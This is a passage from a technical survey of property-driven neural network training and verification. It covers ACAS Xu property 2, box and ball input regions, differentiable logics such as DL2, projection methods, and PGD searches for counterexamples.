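These requirements conflict wherever two cubes overlap and their centres have different labels, because the network would have to give both labels there. Cubes that cover a connected region form chains of touching or overlapping cubes, so a network that met all the requirements would give the same advisory everywhere in the region. Adversarial training minimises an average, so in practice it produces a compromise near the boundaries between advisories. Property 2 causes no such conflict, because it does not prescribe which advisory the network gives.

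*Property-Driven Training*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, describes a similar problem with data augmentation, which adds training points from the balls and copies the labels of their centres. If the true boundary between two classes runs through a ball, some of the copied labels are wrong. The tutorial also reports results for a small classifier of clothing images, tested on 500 examples at four increasing radii. As the balls grew, the share of examples for which the verifier could prove robustness fell from 82.6% to 29.8%, 3.8% and then 0%.

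### Sampling from the region

The coverage calculation is an argument against using only balls around existing data points, but an engineer who knows the region can also add new points inside it. For network N<sub>2,7</sub>, at least 2.35% of the region violates property 2, so 200 random points from the region would have about a 99% chance of including a violation. Sampling from the whole input space would take about a million points to reach the same chance. So at the start of training, most of the benefit comes from knowing the region, and plain sampling finds violations almost as reliably as PGD.

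Sampling becomes much less useful as training succeeds. If only a millionth of the region still violates the property, it takes about 4.6 million random points to have a 99% chance of finding a violation. A gradient search can follow the slope of the loss towards such a small area, but it may miss it.

An engineer might also label the new points and use ordinary training instead of a property loss. For ACAS Xu, the labels could come from the lookup table, and for the vancomycin network, from the dosing rule. This works only if the source of the labels satisfies the property. If the ACAS Xu table ranks "clear of conflict" worst somewhere in property 2's region, additional labels from there will train the network to violate the property.

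### What a label leaves open

Even balls that cover the entire region do not guarantee property 2, because keeping the label fixes only which advisory has the lowest (best) score, while property 2 concerns which has the highest. A network that scores weak left 0.1, the other turns 0.5 and clear of conflict 0.9 throughout a ball keeps the label "weak left" by a wide margin, but it violates property 2 at every point because clear of conflict has the highest score.

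If the label is "clear of conflict", keeping that label guarantees that property 2 holds, because the lowest score cannot also be the highest. But the networks that violate property 2 are biased towards repeating a turn.

Requiring the output to stay close to f(x) can work better. If a turn's score exceeds the clear-of-conflict score by more than 2δ at the data point, and no score changes by more than δ in the ball, that turn scores higher than clear of conflict throughout the ball. But the same requirement also preserves mistakes. If the clear-of-conflict score exceeds every turn's score by more than 2δ at the data point, a network that meets the requirement violates property 2 throughout the ball.

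A property loss doesn't need labels. Property 2 rules out only rankings where "clear of conflict" has the highest score, which are 24 of the 120 possible orders of five scores. Any other order is acceptable, and the data loss can determine which one the network produces. Fischer and colleagues apply the same idea to images. Their constraint requires the total probability of the classes for people, such as "baby", "boy" and "woman", to be either very low or very high. It doesn't specify which, so it can be used to train on unlabelled images.

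This freedom is a drawback when the correct output is known. For an intruder on a collision course, the property "do not advise clear of conflict" gives the network less guidance than a correct label does. Property training therefore complements labelled data rather than replacing it.

### Input scales and a shared formula

A ball with a single ε extends the same distance in every input dimension, although the inputs' physical ranges can differ greatly. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) study a controller for a small gliding drone whose pitch angle ranges over about 0.86 radians and whose horizontal position ranges over about 41 metres. With an ε of 0.1 in these units, a ball would span 23% of the pitch range but only 0.5% of the position range.

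Kessler and colleagues solved this by normalising the inputs before adversarial training. This removes much of the supposed advantage of boxes, because any single box becomes a cube after subtracting its centre from the inputs and dividing each input by half the box's width in that dimension. PGD therefore runs the same algorithm in a box as in a ball, with different limits. Boxes become more useful when several properties apply to one network. Property 5 allows only a very narrow band of intruder headings and property 2 allows them all, so no common scale turns both regions into cubes of the same size.

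A written formula can also supply both the training loss and the verifier's query, as in Vehicle. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) argues that every method of training for robustness optimizes for a particular logical property, explicitly or implicitly. If nobody states that property, the verifier may check a different one from the one the network was trained to satisfy.

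In the drone study, Kessler and colleagues trained for Lipschitz robustness, which limits the change in output to L times the change in input. Marabou could not handle this condition in the form they needed, so they verified a weaker one that sets a fixed limit on the change in output. Proving the weaker condition does not show that training achieved Lipschitz robustness.

One can also write ε-ball robustness as a formula in Vehicle and derive both the loss and the verifier's query from it. The benefit of a shared formula comes from stating the property explicitly and does not require a large region or a disjunctive postcondition, so it is available to ordinary adversarial training as well.

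### Boxes against cubes for text classifiers

Casadio and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of region. They trained networks to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot or requests medical advice, both of which a chatbot must handle with care. Each network had 30 inputs and two layers, with 128 and 2 units. The robot data contained 3,400 positive training sentences and the medical data contained 989.

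Casadio and colleagues used a program to generate variants of each positive sentence with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. They then drew the smallest box containing the embeddings of the sentence and its variants. They also drew cubes of radius 0.05 around the embeddings of the original sentences. They trained separate networks with the same architecture, some with PGD in the boxes, some with PGD in the cubes, and others on the variants as additional labelled data.

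The table gives the share of boxes in which the verifier proved that the network keeps the correct label. The tests used the boxes for changed words in the robot data and for rephrased sentences in the medical data. The verifier ERAN computes approximate bounds, so it can fail to prove a property that holds. Marabou searches exactly but may run out of time.

| Training method | Robot, ERAN | Robot, Marabou | Medical, ERAN | Medical, Marabou |
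|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.80% | 11.69% | 50.09% | 61.57% |
| Variants added as data | 0.24% | 11.30% | 28.59% | 38.22% |
| PGD in cubes | 10.16% | 41.93% | 59.76% | 66.22% |
| PGD in boxes for typing errors | 8.97% | 41.93% | 55.44% | 76.58% |
| PGD in boxes of the kind tested | 10.75% | 45.12% | 57.36% | 82.24% |

On the robot data, switching from ordinary training to PGD matters much more than the shape of the region. With Marabou, PGD in cubes raises the share by 30 percentage points, and the matching boxes add three more. On the medical data, the share is 16 points higher with boxes than with cubes under Marabou, but about two points lower under ERAN. Marabou's result is better evidence about the networks themselves, since ERAN's also depends on how well its approximations suit each network.

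Marabou's figures are also inexact. For the medical network trained in the same kind of boxes as those tested, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the boxes and Marabou proved 82.24%, so Marabou left at least six percentage points of provable cases undecided. Such cases could explain the three-point difference on the robot data, but they less easily explain the 16-point difference on the medical data.

The boxes for rephrased sentences also have 200 times the volume of the cubes. In 30 dimensions, their sides are only about 19% longer on average, but size as well as shape may have contributed to the result. The network trained in the boxes was also less accurate on medical test sentences, at 93.49% compared with 95.04% for the network trained in the cubes.

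Adding the variants as training data lowered the share of proofs in all four columns, but raised accuracy on the robot test data. A few extra points per sentence evidently did not replace the search for the worst point. This result may not hold for a controller with five inputs, where an engineer can sample a region far more densely.

Casadio and colleagues also tried boxes drawn around clusters of sentences, which were on average roughly two to three and a half times as wide as the cubes. Even after PGD training in large boxes, ERAN verified at most 6% of them. Such a box may contain points that should have a different label, and then no accurate network can satisfy the requirement. Property 2 also covers a large region, but its postcondition allows the correct advisory to vary within that region.

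This experiment tests only the shape and size of the region. Every box still surrounds a data point, and the network still has to give every point in a box the same label.

### Property losses against ε-balls for a drone

Flinkow and colleagues also changed the loss in their experiments on the gliding drone. One rule required the controller to pitch the drone down whenever it was far above its target line. Constraint security for this rule was 34.38% for a network trained only on data and 98.44% for one trained with the loss from *DL2*. This comparison does not show how much ordinary adversarial training would have achieved.

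Kessler and colleagues supply part of the missing comparison. They trained one network on data alone and another with an added loss term, the steepest slope that PGD found in ε-balls. They compared these with networks trained for specific rules using two differentiable logics, *DL2* and Gödel logic. For each network, they used Marabou to search for the smallest height above the line from which the pitch-down rule always held. A smaller height is better, and the networks trained for rules had a target height of 2 metres.

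The result was 46 metres for ordinary training, 30 for ε-balls, 30 for *DL2* and 27 for Gödel logic. The ε-ball network matched the *DL2* network even though, unlike the *DL2* and Gödel logic networks, it had not been trained on the rule. Kessler and colleagues consider the guaranteed regions too far from the line to be useful. Measured by horizontal and vertical position, a height of 30 metres covers about 13% of the area where the 2-metre rule should hold, and 27 metres covers about 19%.

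According to the input ranges that Flinkow and colleagues list, the drone can be at most 45.91 metres above the line, so the region for the 46-metre value is empty and the proof is trivial. The mirror-image rule, to pitch up when far below the line, gave 42 metres for all four methods. These proofs are trivial too, because the drone can be at most 41.20 metres below the line. If both studies used the same ranges, the equal scores on this rule mean that none of the methods produced a useful guarantee.

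These results are too limited to show that property losses add nothing. Kessler and colleagues compared single networks and mention differences in network structure and unresolved problems with Marabou. The training regions also differed from the verified one. The rule compares height with horizontal position, which a box with constant bounds cannot express. Flinkow and colleagues therefore set the height limit using each data point's horizontal position, while Marabou checked the full relation between the two inputs.

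In a separate test of the whole control system, with all other starting values fixed, the ε-ball network brought the drone to within 2 metres of the line after 20 seconds from every starting height considered, but the network trained only on data did not. Kessler and colleagues caution that part of the difference may come from how well each network had learned the original control task. The test did not include the networks trained with differentiable logics.

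## Turning the precondition into a region and projecting onto it

A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns a logical formula into a number with usable gradients. In principle, it could turn the whole property P(x) → Q(f(x)) into one loss that training could evaluate at any input, without treating the precondition P separately. This works badly in practice, so *DL2* and its successors take P out of the formula and use it only to limit where to search for violations.

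### The precondition inside the loss

Fischer and colleagues designed *DL2* so that a formula holds exactly when its loss is zero. An inequality t ≤ t′ has the loss max(t − t′, 0), and "or" multiplies the losses of its two parts. There is no separate rule for "if P, then Q", but this means the same as "not P, or Q", so

L(P → Q) = L(¬P) · L(Q)

Suppose that P is x ≥ 0.6. Then ¬P is x < 0.6, and its loss at any x above 0.6 is x − 0.6. A violation of Q at x = 1 is weighted by 0.4, and the same violation at x = 0.601 by 0.001, although the property forbids both equally. The weight also scales the gradient, so training hardly corrects violations just inside the region. But violations are likely there, because the property allows the output to break Q just below 0.6, and the output of a continuous network cannot jump to a permitted value at exactly 0.6.

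Each further bound in P multiplies the weight by another factor. ACAS Xu property 2 sets a minimum distance, a minimum speed for the ownship and a maximum speed for the intruder. If every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the three factors are at most 0.079, 0.05 and 0.05, so no violation in the region can have a weight above 0.0002. In feet and feet per second, the maximum weight is 15.9 million, so the balance between the property and the data would depend on the choice of units.

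Other logics have different problems. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) lists the rules of six logics, including product logic, in which truth values run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). If P has the truth value p and Q has q, "not P, or Q" has the value 1 − p + pq, so p is the weight on q. This weight equals 1 inside the region but falls only gradually outside it, so training also pushes the network towards Q at inputs where the property doesn't require it.

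*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) defines an implication as the loss of Q minus the loss of P. P does not contain the network, so the gradient for the weights comes from Q alone and is equally strong inside and outside the region. The paper's training objective searches an ε-cube around each data point rather than using this implication to mark out a region.

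The table gives the weight of Q for the precondition x ≥ 0.6 under these three rules.

| x | Correct weight | *DL2* | Product logic | Quantitative linear logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.601 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

A factor that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside would give the correct weights. But its slope is zero on both sides of the boundary, so a gradient search starting outside the region could not use it to reach the region.

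### Two terms on different scales

*DL2* trains in two nested steps. For each data point x, an adversary looks for an input z at which the constraint φ fails. An optimiser then changes the weights θ to make φ hold at that input. Since a loss of zero means "true", the adversary minimises the loss of the negated constraint:

z* = argmin<sub>z</sub> L(¬φ)(x, z, θ)

The optimiser then minimises the average of L(φ)(x, z*, θ) over the training data.

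If φ is P → Q, its negation is "P and not Q". *DL2* adds losses for "and", so the adversary minimises L(P) + L(¬Q). For robustness in an ε-ball, with the requirement that the score of the correct class y exceeds δ, this becomes

max(0, ‖x − z‖ − ε) + max(0, score<sub>y</sub>(z) − δ)

The sum avoids the tiny weights of the product, but Fischer and colleagues found it hard to minimise. The two terms differ in magnitude, and a gradient method greedily reduces one instead of both.

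Suppose again that the precondition is x ≥ 0.6, with L(P) = max(0, 0.6 − x), and that L(¬Q) falls by 20 for every unit that x decreases. A search that starts at 0.7 moves left and leaves the region. Outside it, each further unit raises the distance term by 1 and lowers the output term by 20, so the search keeps going. It ends at an input that violates both P and Q, which is not a counterexample. A larger weight on the distance term would help until the network's slopes change, which they do throughout training.

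The solution of Fischer and colleagues relies on the fact that some input conditions need no gradient search. If z has left the ball, the nearest point of the ball satisfies the distance condition at once. They therefore extract from ¬φ every condition that confines z to a convex set with an efficient projection, such as a line segment or a ball. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) They remove these conditions from the loss and give them to PGD as a region B:

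z* ≈ argmin<sub>z ∈ B</sub> L(ψ)(x, z, θ)

where ψ is what remains of ¬φ. For P → Q, that is just ¬Q. PGD projects after every step, so all the points it keeps lie in the region, and any violation of Q among them is a counterexample.

In the published algorithm, this extraction applies only to the adversary. The optimiser still uses the loss of the full constraint φ, so if φ contained the implication, the weight of 0.001 would reappear in that loss. Fischer and colleagues avoid this in their main robustness experiment by writing the constraint as "for all z in the ball, Q holds", so that only Q enters the loss. The objective in the 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues keeps P out of the loss for every property, using it only to define the region over which the loss is maximised.

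Extraction also shortens the loss. *DL2* can search for an image that meets stated conditions. Requiring every pixel value in a small colour image to lie between 0 and 255 takes 6,144 inequalities, which Fischer and colleagues pass to the optimiser as bounds. In their example of such a search, this leaves 11 terms in the loss.

*Vehicle* (2024) presents a specification language of the same name, whose compiler automates the separation by splitting a property into constraints on the input and constraints on the network's behaviour. The compiler translates only the constraints on the network into a loss. The input constraints define the set that "for all x" ranges over, and training draws its samples from that set. For the verifier, the compiler also converts the bounds into the network's own units. In the paper's example, a car controller reads positions between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, which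 the normalisation (x + 4)/8 maps to the range 0.09375 to 0.90625.

### From a formula to a box

Flinkow and colleagues give rules for building the region from P. They assume that every input has default limits.

- A bound l ≤ x<sub>i</sub> ≤ u becomes a box with these limits for input i and the default limits for all other inputs.
- "And" becomes the intersection of two regions.
- "Or" becomes their union.
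- "Not" becomes the complement, which is everything outside the region but within the default limits.
- A precondition that no input can satisfy becomes the empty set.

The intersection of two boxes is a box, with the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds for each input. A precondition that joins bounds only with "and" therefore gives a single box. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues limit their preconditions to this case for simplicity.

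For property 2, again using the ranges in property 7 as the default limits, the rules give the same box as in the coverage calculation, with the intruder's speed between 0 and 60 feet per second.

When Flinkow and colleagues work through this example, their equation (8) mistakenly lists 60 feet per second as a lower bound on the intruder's speed and leaves the upper bound at its default. The resulting box contains intruders at 60 to 1,200 feet per second. It is 19 times as large as the correct box and overlaps it only where the speed is exactly 60. This did not affect their experiments, which used other networks because the ACAS Xu training data are not public. But anyone who copied the equation would train the network on fast intruders instead of slow ones. Checking whether the box contains a known state, such as an intruder at 30 feet per second, reveals the error.

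The default limits also need care because Flinkow and colleagues infer them from the data. If the slowest intruder in a data set flew at 20 feet per second, the training region would start at that speed, while a verifier using the physical limits would also check speeds from 0 to 20.

### Clipping

To project a point onto a box, PGD clips each input separately:

Π(x)<sub>i</sub> = min(max(x<sub>i</sub>, l<sub>i</sub>), u<sub>i</sub>)

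For example, if a step in the search for property 2 gives a distance of 55,000 feet and an ownship speed of 1,210 feet per second, clipping changes these values to 55,947.691 and 1,200 and leaves the other three inputs unchanged. The result is the point in the box nearest to the unclipped point, because the squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per input, and clipping makes each term as small as possible. Rescaling an input doesn't change this, so clipping in feet and clipping in normalised units give the same physical state.

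If a lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the box is empty, but the formula still returns the upper bound, and training continues on an input that violates the lower bound. A program should therefore check that l<sub>i</sub> ≤ u<sub>i</sub> for every i before training starts.

Projected data points are also poor starting points for searching a fixed region. If the data were spread evenly over the ACAS Xu input space, 83% of the points would violate all three of property 2's bounds. Clipping would move all of these points to a distance of 55,947.691 feet and speeds of 1,145 and 60, so they would differ only in the two angles. Starting from random points in the box avoids this crowding at one edge.

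The slowdown from searching over a region during training seems to depend mostly on the number of PGD steps, each of which needs a gradient through the network. Fischer and colleagues report that training with such a search took roughly ten times as long per epoch as training on data alone, and they attribute this to slow projections. But most of their regions were cubes restricted to valid pixel values. These are boxes, so projecting onto them only requires clipping the image, which is much faster than computing a gradient. Robustness training on small photographs used 7 steps and took about 10 times as long as ordinary training, while on handwritten digits it used 50 steps and took 61 times as long. There are exceptions, such as another property on the same digits, which also used 50 steps but took less than six times as long.

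### Unions and complements

A precondition containing "or" can describe a region that is not a box. For example, an intruder almost directly behind the ownship has an angle close to π or close to −π, so "within 0.1 radians of straight behind" describes two boxes at opposite ends of the range. Their union is not convex, because the midpoint between them is an angle of 0, which is straight ahead and in neither box.

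Projecting onto a union of boxes requires only clipping the point to each box and keeping the nearest result, but the search then tends to stay in the box where it started. With the boxes [0, 0.2] and [0.8, 1], a step from 0.2 to 0.25 is projected back to 0.2, and only a step past 0.5 would reach the other box. Searching each box separately and keeping the point with the highest property loss works better. Splitting the search this way doesn't exclude the maximum over the union, which is the largest of the maxima over the boxes, but k boxes require k searches. A verifier can also treat the boxes separately, because the property holds on the union if it holds on every box.

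Negation also produces unions. A point lies outside a box if it violates at least one of the box's bounds. A box in m dimensions has 2m bounds, so its complement is a union of up to 2m boxes, each reversing one bound and leaving the other inputs at their default limits. With five inputs, there could be ten boxes, but the complement of property 2's region needs only three because the other seven bounds coincide with the limits of the input space. These three boxes cover distances below 55,947.691 feet, ownship speeds below 1,145 and intruder speeds above 60. They overlap, which wastes a little computation but is otherwise harmless.

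The number of boxes can grow quickly when a formula nests these operations. A point outside two boxes must violate at least one bound of each. With five inputs, each box has ten bounds, so there are up to 100 combinations, although many may be empty. The rules of Flinkow and colleagues define all these sets but do not specify how to search them. Their software stores a single box, with one lower and one upper bound per input, so a user with a more complicated precondition has to list the boxes and combine the results.

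### Preconditions that relate inputs

Property 2 expresses "much slower than the ownship" through two constants: at least 1,145 feet per second for the ownship and at most 60 for the intruder. Together they guarantee a difference of at least 1,085. A more direct precondition would be

v<sub>own</sub> − v<sub>int</sub> ≥ 1,085

This also allows an ownship at 1,200 and an intruder at 115, which the constants exclude. But the bound on one speed now depends on the other, so the region is no longer a box. Kessler and colleagues needed such relations for their gliding drone and warn that not every verifier supports them, although Marabou does.

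A single linear inequality a · x ≤ b describes a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. Several inequalities joined by "and" describe a polytope. *DNNV* (2021) proves that any such combination can take the form Ax ≤ b, with one row of the matrix A for each inequality. A box is a polytope in which each row involves only one input.

The formula for projecting onto a half-space is

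Π(x) = x − (max(0, a · x − b) / ‖a‖²) · a

If the point already satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and the point does not move. Otherwise, the shortest path to the boundary runs along a, and the fraction gives the distance to move in multiples of a.

For example, suppose the point is (0.2, 0.8) and the condition is x<sub>2</sub> ≤ x<sub>1</sub>. In the standard form this is −x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. At this point, the left side exceeds the bound by 0.6, and ‖a‖² is 2, so the projection moves the point by −0.3 times a, to (0.5, 0.5).

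Unlike clipping, this projection depends on the units. If someone measures the second input in units a tenth as large, the same point becomes (0.2, 8) and the condition becomes x<sub>2</sub> ≤ 10x<sub>1</sub>. The nearest point is about (0.794, 7.94), which is (0.794, 0.794) in the old units. Both results satisfy the condition, but PGD continues from a different point in each case. It makes sense to project in the same normalised units that PGD uses for its steps, after converting a and b.

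### Combining a relation with a box

Inputs also have limits, so in practice a half-space is always combined with a box. Suppose the point must also lie in [0, 0.4] × [0.3, 1]. Clipping (0.5, 0.5) to this box gives (0.4, 0.5), which violates x<sub>2</sub> ≤ x<sub>1</sub>. Projecting onto the half-space again gives (0.45, 0.45), and clipping that gives (0.4, 0.45). This method, called alternating projections, halves the remaining violation each round here, and the points approach (0.4, 0.4), which satisfies both conditions.

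The method is easy to program and each round takes little computation, but it may need many rounds. In the example, it takes 18 clips to bring the violation below one millionth. Flinkow and colleagues used 50 PGD steps and 80 restarts for the drone. A search with those settings makes 4,000 projections for one data point, and each would need its own rounds. If the method stops early, the point may still lie slightly outside the region, so a program should check any supposed counterexample against the original inequalities.

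Alternating projections also do not always find the nearest point. From (−0.3, 0.9), clipping first gives (0, 0.9), and later rounds lead to (0.4, 0.4). But (0.3, 0.3) also satisfies both conditions and is closer to the starting point. The error matters little when PGD takes small steps from inside the region, because the point never lands far outside it.

Dykstra's method finds the nearest point by undoing the movement from the last projection onto each set before projecting onto that set again. In the example, the clip moves the first input by 0.3, and the half-space projection leads to (0.45, 0.45). Before the second clip, the method undoes the 0.3 movement, which gives (0.15, 0.45), a point already inside the box. It then undoes the earlier half-space movement, which returns it to (−0.3, 0.9), and projecting from there gives (0.3, 0.3). The method has to store one correction for each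 set, and it is not necessarily faster than plain alternation. From (0.2, 0.8), both produce the same slowly converging points.

For one half-space and one box, a simpler method is exact up to rounding. The nearest point has the form clip(x − t · a) for some t ≥ 0, and increasing t never raises the left side of the inequality, so bisection can find the smallest t that satisfies it. Starting from (0.2, 0.8), t = 0.4 moves the point to (0.6, 0.4), and clipping gives (0.4, 0.4).

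With several relations, one can state the projection as a quadratic program:

minimise ‖z − x‖² subject to Az ≤ b and l ≤ z ≤ u

Standard solvers find the nearest point in any polytope with high accuracy. Many solve a system of linear equations in every iteration, and the computation this takes can grow with the cube of the number of inputs. This is manageable for one projection with five or six inputs, but it becomes an obstacle when training needs thousands of projections per data point or when the inputs are images.

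These methods also behave differently when the region is empty. If the box in the example were [0, 0.4] × [0.5, 1], no point in it would satisfy x<sub>2</sub> ≤ x<sub>1</sub>. Alternating projections would then move back and forth between (0.4, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.45) forever, whereas a quadratic programming solver would normally report that no solution exists. Running such a solver once before training takes little compute and tests whether the region is empty.

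### Changing the variables

Sometimes a change of variables turns the region back into a box, so the search can clip as usual. Katz and colleagues describe global adversarial robustness, a property that compares the network's outputs at any two nearby inputs x and x′, anywhere in the input space. They encode it with two copies of the network. The precondition relates the inputs of one copy to those of the other, so it is not a box. Substituting x′ = x + d makes it one, because x and d each have constant limits. This loses little, although x + d can leave the input space near its edge.

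The change of variables can also remove one constraint that relates two variables and create another. If the speed difference d = v<sub>own</sub> − v<sub>int</sub> replaces v<sub>int</sub> as a variable, the condition d ≥ 1,085 is a constant bound. But the intruder's speed is now v<sub>own</sub> − d, so the requirement that it be nonnegative relates two variables.

A nonlinear change can remove the relation completely. In the earlier example, the two conditions leave a triangle with corners (0.3, 0.3), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4). Every point in it has the form

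x<sub>2</sub> = 0.3 + w · (x<sub>1</sub> − 0.3)

with x<sub>1</sub> between 0.3 and 0.4 and w between 0 and 1. The search can vary x<sub>1</sub> and w in a box and never leave the triangle. The disadvantage is distortion. At x<sub>1</sub> = 0.301, moving w all the way from 0 to 1 changes x<sub>2</sub> by only 0.001, so the search hardly moves there. Random samples crowd into the same corner: half of them fall in the left half of the triangle, which has only a quarter of its area. The product of two variables also makes the formula unsuitable for verifiers that accept only linear conditions, so verification has to use the original relation.

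This idea also helps with regions defined by examples, such as a sentence and its variants. Flinkow and colleagues note that the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing these points, would describe the region more accurately than a box but takes a lot of computation to construct. That computation goes into finding the hull's faces, which a gradient search does not need. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the examples, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so the search can vary the weights instead of the input. It then has one variable per example, and many combinations of weights may describe the same input.

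### Replacing the region with boxes

The remaining option is to replace the region with the smallest box that encloses it. Projection and verification stay simple, and a proof for the box covers the whole region. But the network also has to satisfy Q at inputs outside the region, where Q may be unnecessary or even contradict the data. For the condition v<sub>own</sub> − v<sub>int</sub> ≥ 1,085, the enclosing box runs from 1,085 to 1,200 for the ownship and from 0 to 115 for the intruder. Its area is twice that of the region, and it includes pairs with a difference of only 970.

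The excess can be much larger with more inputs. If a precondition requires five inputs between 0 and 1 to be in descending order, the region fills only 1/120 of its enclosing box. Discarding random samples that break the precondition would leave fewer than one in a hundred.

A box inside the region has the opposite drawback. It constrains the network only where the precondition holds, but it leaves the rest of the region out of both training and verification. In the plane of the two speeds, property 2's constants define such a box, which covers 49.9% of the region where the difference is at least 1,085. No single box could cover more than half. Nine boxes arranged like a staircase could cover 90%, but they would require nine searches and nine verification queries instead of one of each.

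## Searching the region for violations

Once training has a box to search, it needs a quantity to maximise there. For ACAS Xu property 2, a simple choice is the margin

m(x) = (score for clear of conflict) − (highest score among the four turns)

The margin is positive where "clear of conflict" has the highest score, so any point in the box with a positive margin is a counterexample. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* uses the same quantity with the opposite sign. However, its printed formula takes the maximum over all five scores, including "clear of conflict", and so never indicates a violation. The maximum should cover only the four turn scores. The mistake is probably only in the text, since the paper's experiments did produce counterexamples.

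### PGD over a box

Over a box, PGD works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting point from the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to each input.
3. Move each input by its step length, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Clip each input to its bounds.
5. Compute the margin at the new point and store the point if its margin is the highest so far.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then begin again from a new random point, for a fixed number of starts.

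The search returns the worst point it has found, which is safer than returning the last one because a step can overshoot a maximum. If the goal is only to show that the property fails, the search can stop at the first point with a positive margin.

Step length matters much more in a box with unequal sides than in a cube. The ACAS Xu networks take normalised inputs, and property 2's box has very unequal sides in those units. The table shows a single step from one starting point, first using 0.1 for every input and then using a quarter of the box's side length for each input.

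| Input | Bounds | Start | Sign of gradient | Step of 0.1 | Clipped | Quarter of the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.6 to 0.68 | 0.62 | + | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.1 | − | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Intruder's heading | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.2 | + | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Ownship's speed | 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.47 | + | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.4825 |
| Intruder's speed | −0.5 to −0.45 | −0.48 | − | −0.58 | −0.5 | −0.4925 |

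The uniform step of 0.1 takes three inputs out of the box, and clipping puts them on the boundary. Since the step is larger than the range of each of these inputs, every later step also takes them to a boundary. The search therefore tests only the extreme distances and speeds. A uniform step of 0.0125 would suit the speeds, but it would need 80 steps to cross the range of an angle.

Step lengths should be proportional to the sides of the box. This has the same effect as rescaling the box to a cube, because rescaling does not change the signs of the gradients. The steps should also shrink during the search, because with a fixed step of a quarter of the side, the search can reach only a few values in each dimension.

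Clipping also creates a boundary that doesn't exist physically. Both angles in property 2's box run from −π to π, and the two ends are the same direction. If the margin is still rising at π, clipping stops the search there instead of letting it continue from −π. The search can wrap the angle instead, so that a normalised value of 0.53 becomes −0.47. The two ends are different inputs to the network, so its scores may jump at that point, but the search still keeps the worst point it has found. Wrapping would be wrong for a property that restricts the angle to a smaller range, as property 5 does.

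### Why a large region is harder to search

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. A small ε-ball may lie within one or a few linear pieces, and if the margin is linear throughout the ball, the signs of its gradient identify the worst corner. A large box contains many pieces, so the gradient at one point gives little information about the margin on the other side of the box.

The margin can have many local maxima. Suppose it has two peaks along one angle, with heights −0.2 and 0.1. A search that starts on the slopes of the lower peak ends at −0.2 and misses the violation at the other peak.

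Violations may also fill only a small pocket of the box. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a search that directs its random samples towards violations without using gradients. For property 2 and network N<sub>2,7</sub>, it needed 36 samples. At least 2.35% of the region violates the property there, so undirected sampling would need about 43 on average at most. For N<sub>1,6</sub>, the search needed 69,740 samples and 19 seconds, and four of its 100 runs found nothing. (N<sub>1,6</sub> is not among the 34 failing networks, because Katz and colleagues did not test property 2 on networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict".)

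Flat gradients are another obstacle. Some property losses equal zero wherever the postcondition holds, so their gradient gives no direction towards a violation.

The repair experiments in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* show that a gradient search can miss violations that exist. The search ran from ten random starts using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each input variable to that variable's recent gradients. On handwritten digits, with ε-balls of radius 0.03, it was ten times as fast as a verifier. On the ACAS Xu networks, it generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks in the experiment violate property 2.

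Small pockets cannot be the whole explanation. For N<sub>2,7</sub>, ten random starting points have a 21% chance of including a violation before the search takes a step. The sampling search needed between 36 and 318 samples to find a violation in eight of the nine networks whose previous advisory was "weak left". The paper does not give a cause. One possible cause is that the gradient of the margin involves only the scores for clear of conflict and the highest-scoring turn. A step that lowers this turn's score can raise another's, and the search may then alternate between the two turns without getting both scores below the score for clear of conflict.

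### Restarts and adaptive steps

The simplest remedy for local maxima is to restart the search from different points. If a fraction b of all starting points leads the search to a violation, the probability that K independent starts all miss is (1 − b)<sup>K</sup>. The last column of the table gives the smallest b for which a search has a 99% chance of finding a violation.

| Problem | Source | Steps | Starts | Steps × starts | Smallest b |
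|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | Flinkow and colleagues, 2025 | 50 | 80 | 4,000 | 5.6% |
| Handwritten digits | Flinkow and colleagues, 2025 | 20 | 30 | 600 | 14% |
| Digits and clothing | Flinkow and colleagues, 2026 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 90% |
| Images of dice | Flinkow and colleagues, 2026 | 30 | 3 | 90 | 78% |
| Selecting images for a verification benchmark | Kaulen and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

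The image searches took place in small cubes, where b is probably large, so two or three starts may be enough. So few starts would be a poor choice for property 2.

Restarts multiply the computation needed. If the drone experiment ran the full search in all 100 epochs, it required 400,000 gradient computations per data point. The 2025 drone and digit experiments together took 26 hours and 37 minutes on rented accelerators. This was feasible because the networks were small; the drone controller had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units.

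Searching a fixed region such as property 2's can take less computation, because every data point shares the same region. Training can keep one pool of points for the whole region and, after each weight update, continue the search from the worst points and replace the rest with new random ones. The weights change little between updates, so the previous worst points are usually still good places to start. The new random points are necessary because violations can appear in parts of the box that the old points never reached.

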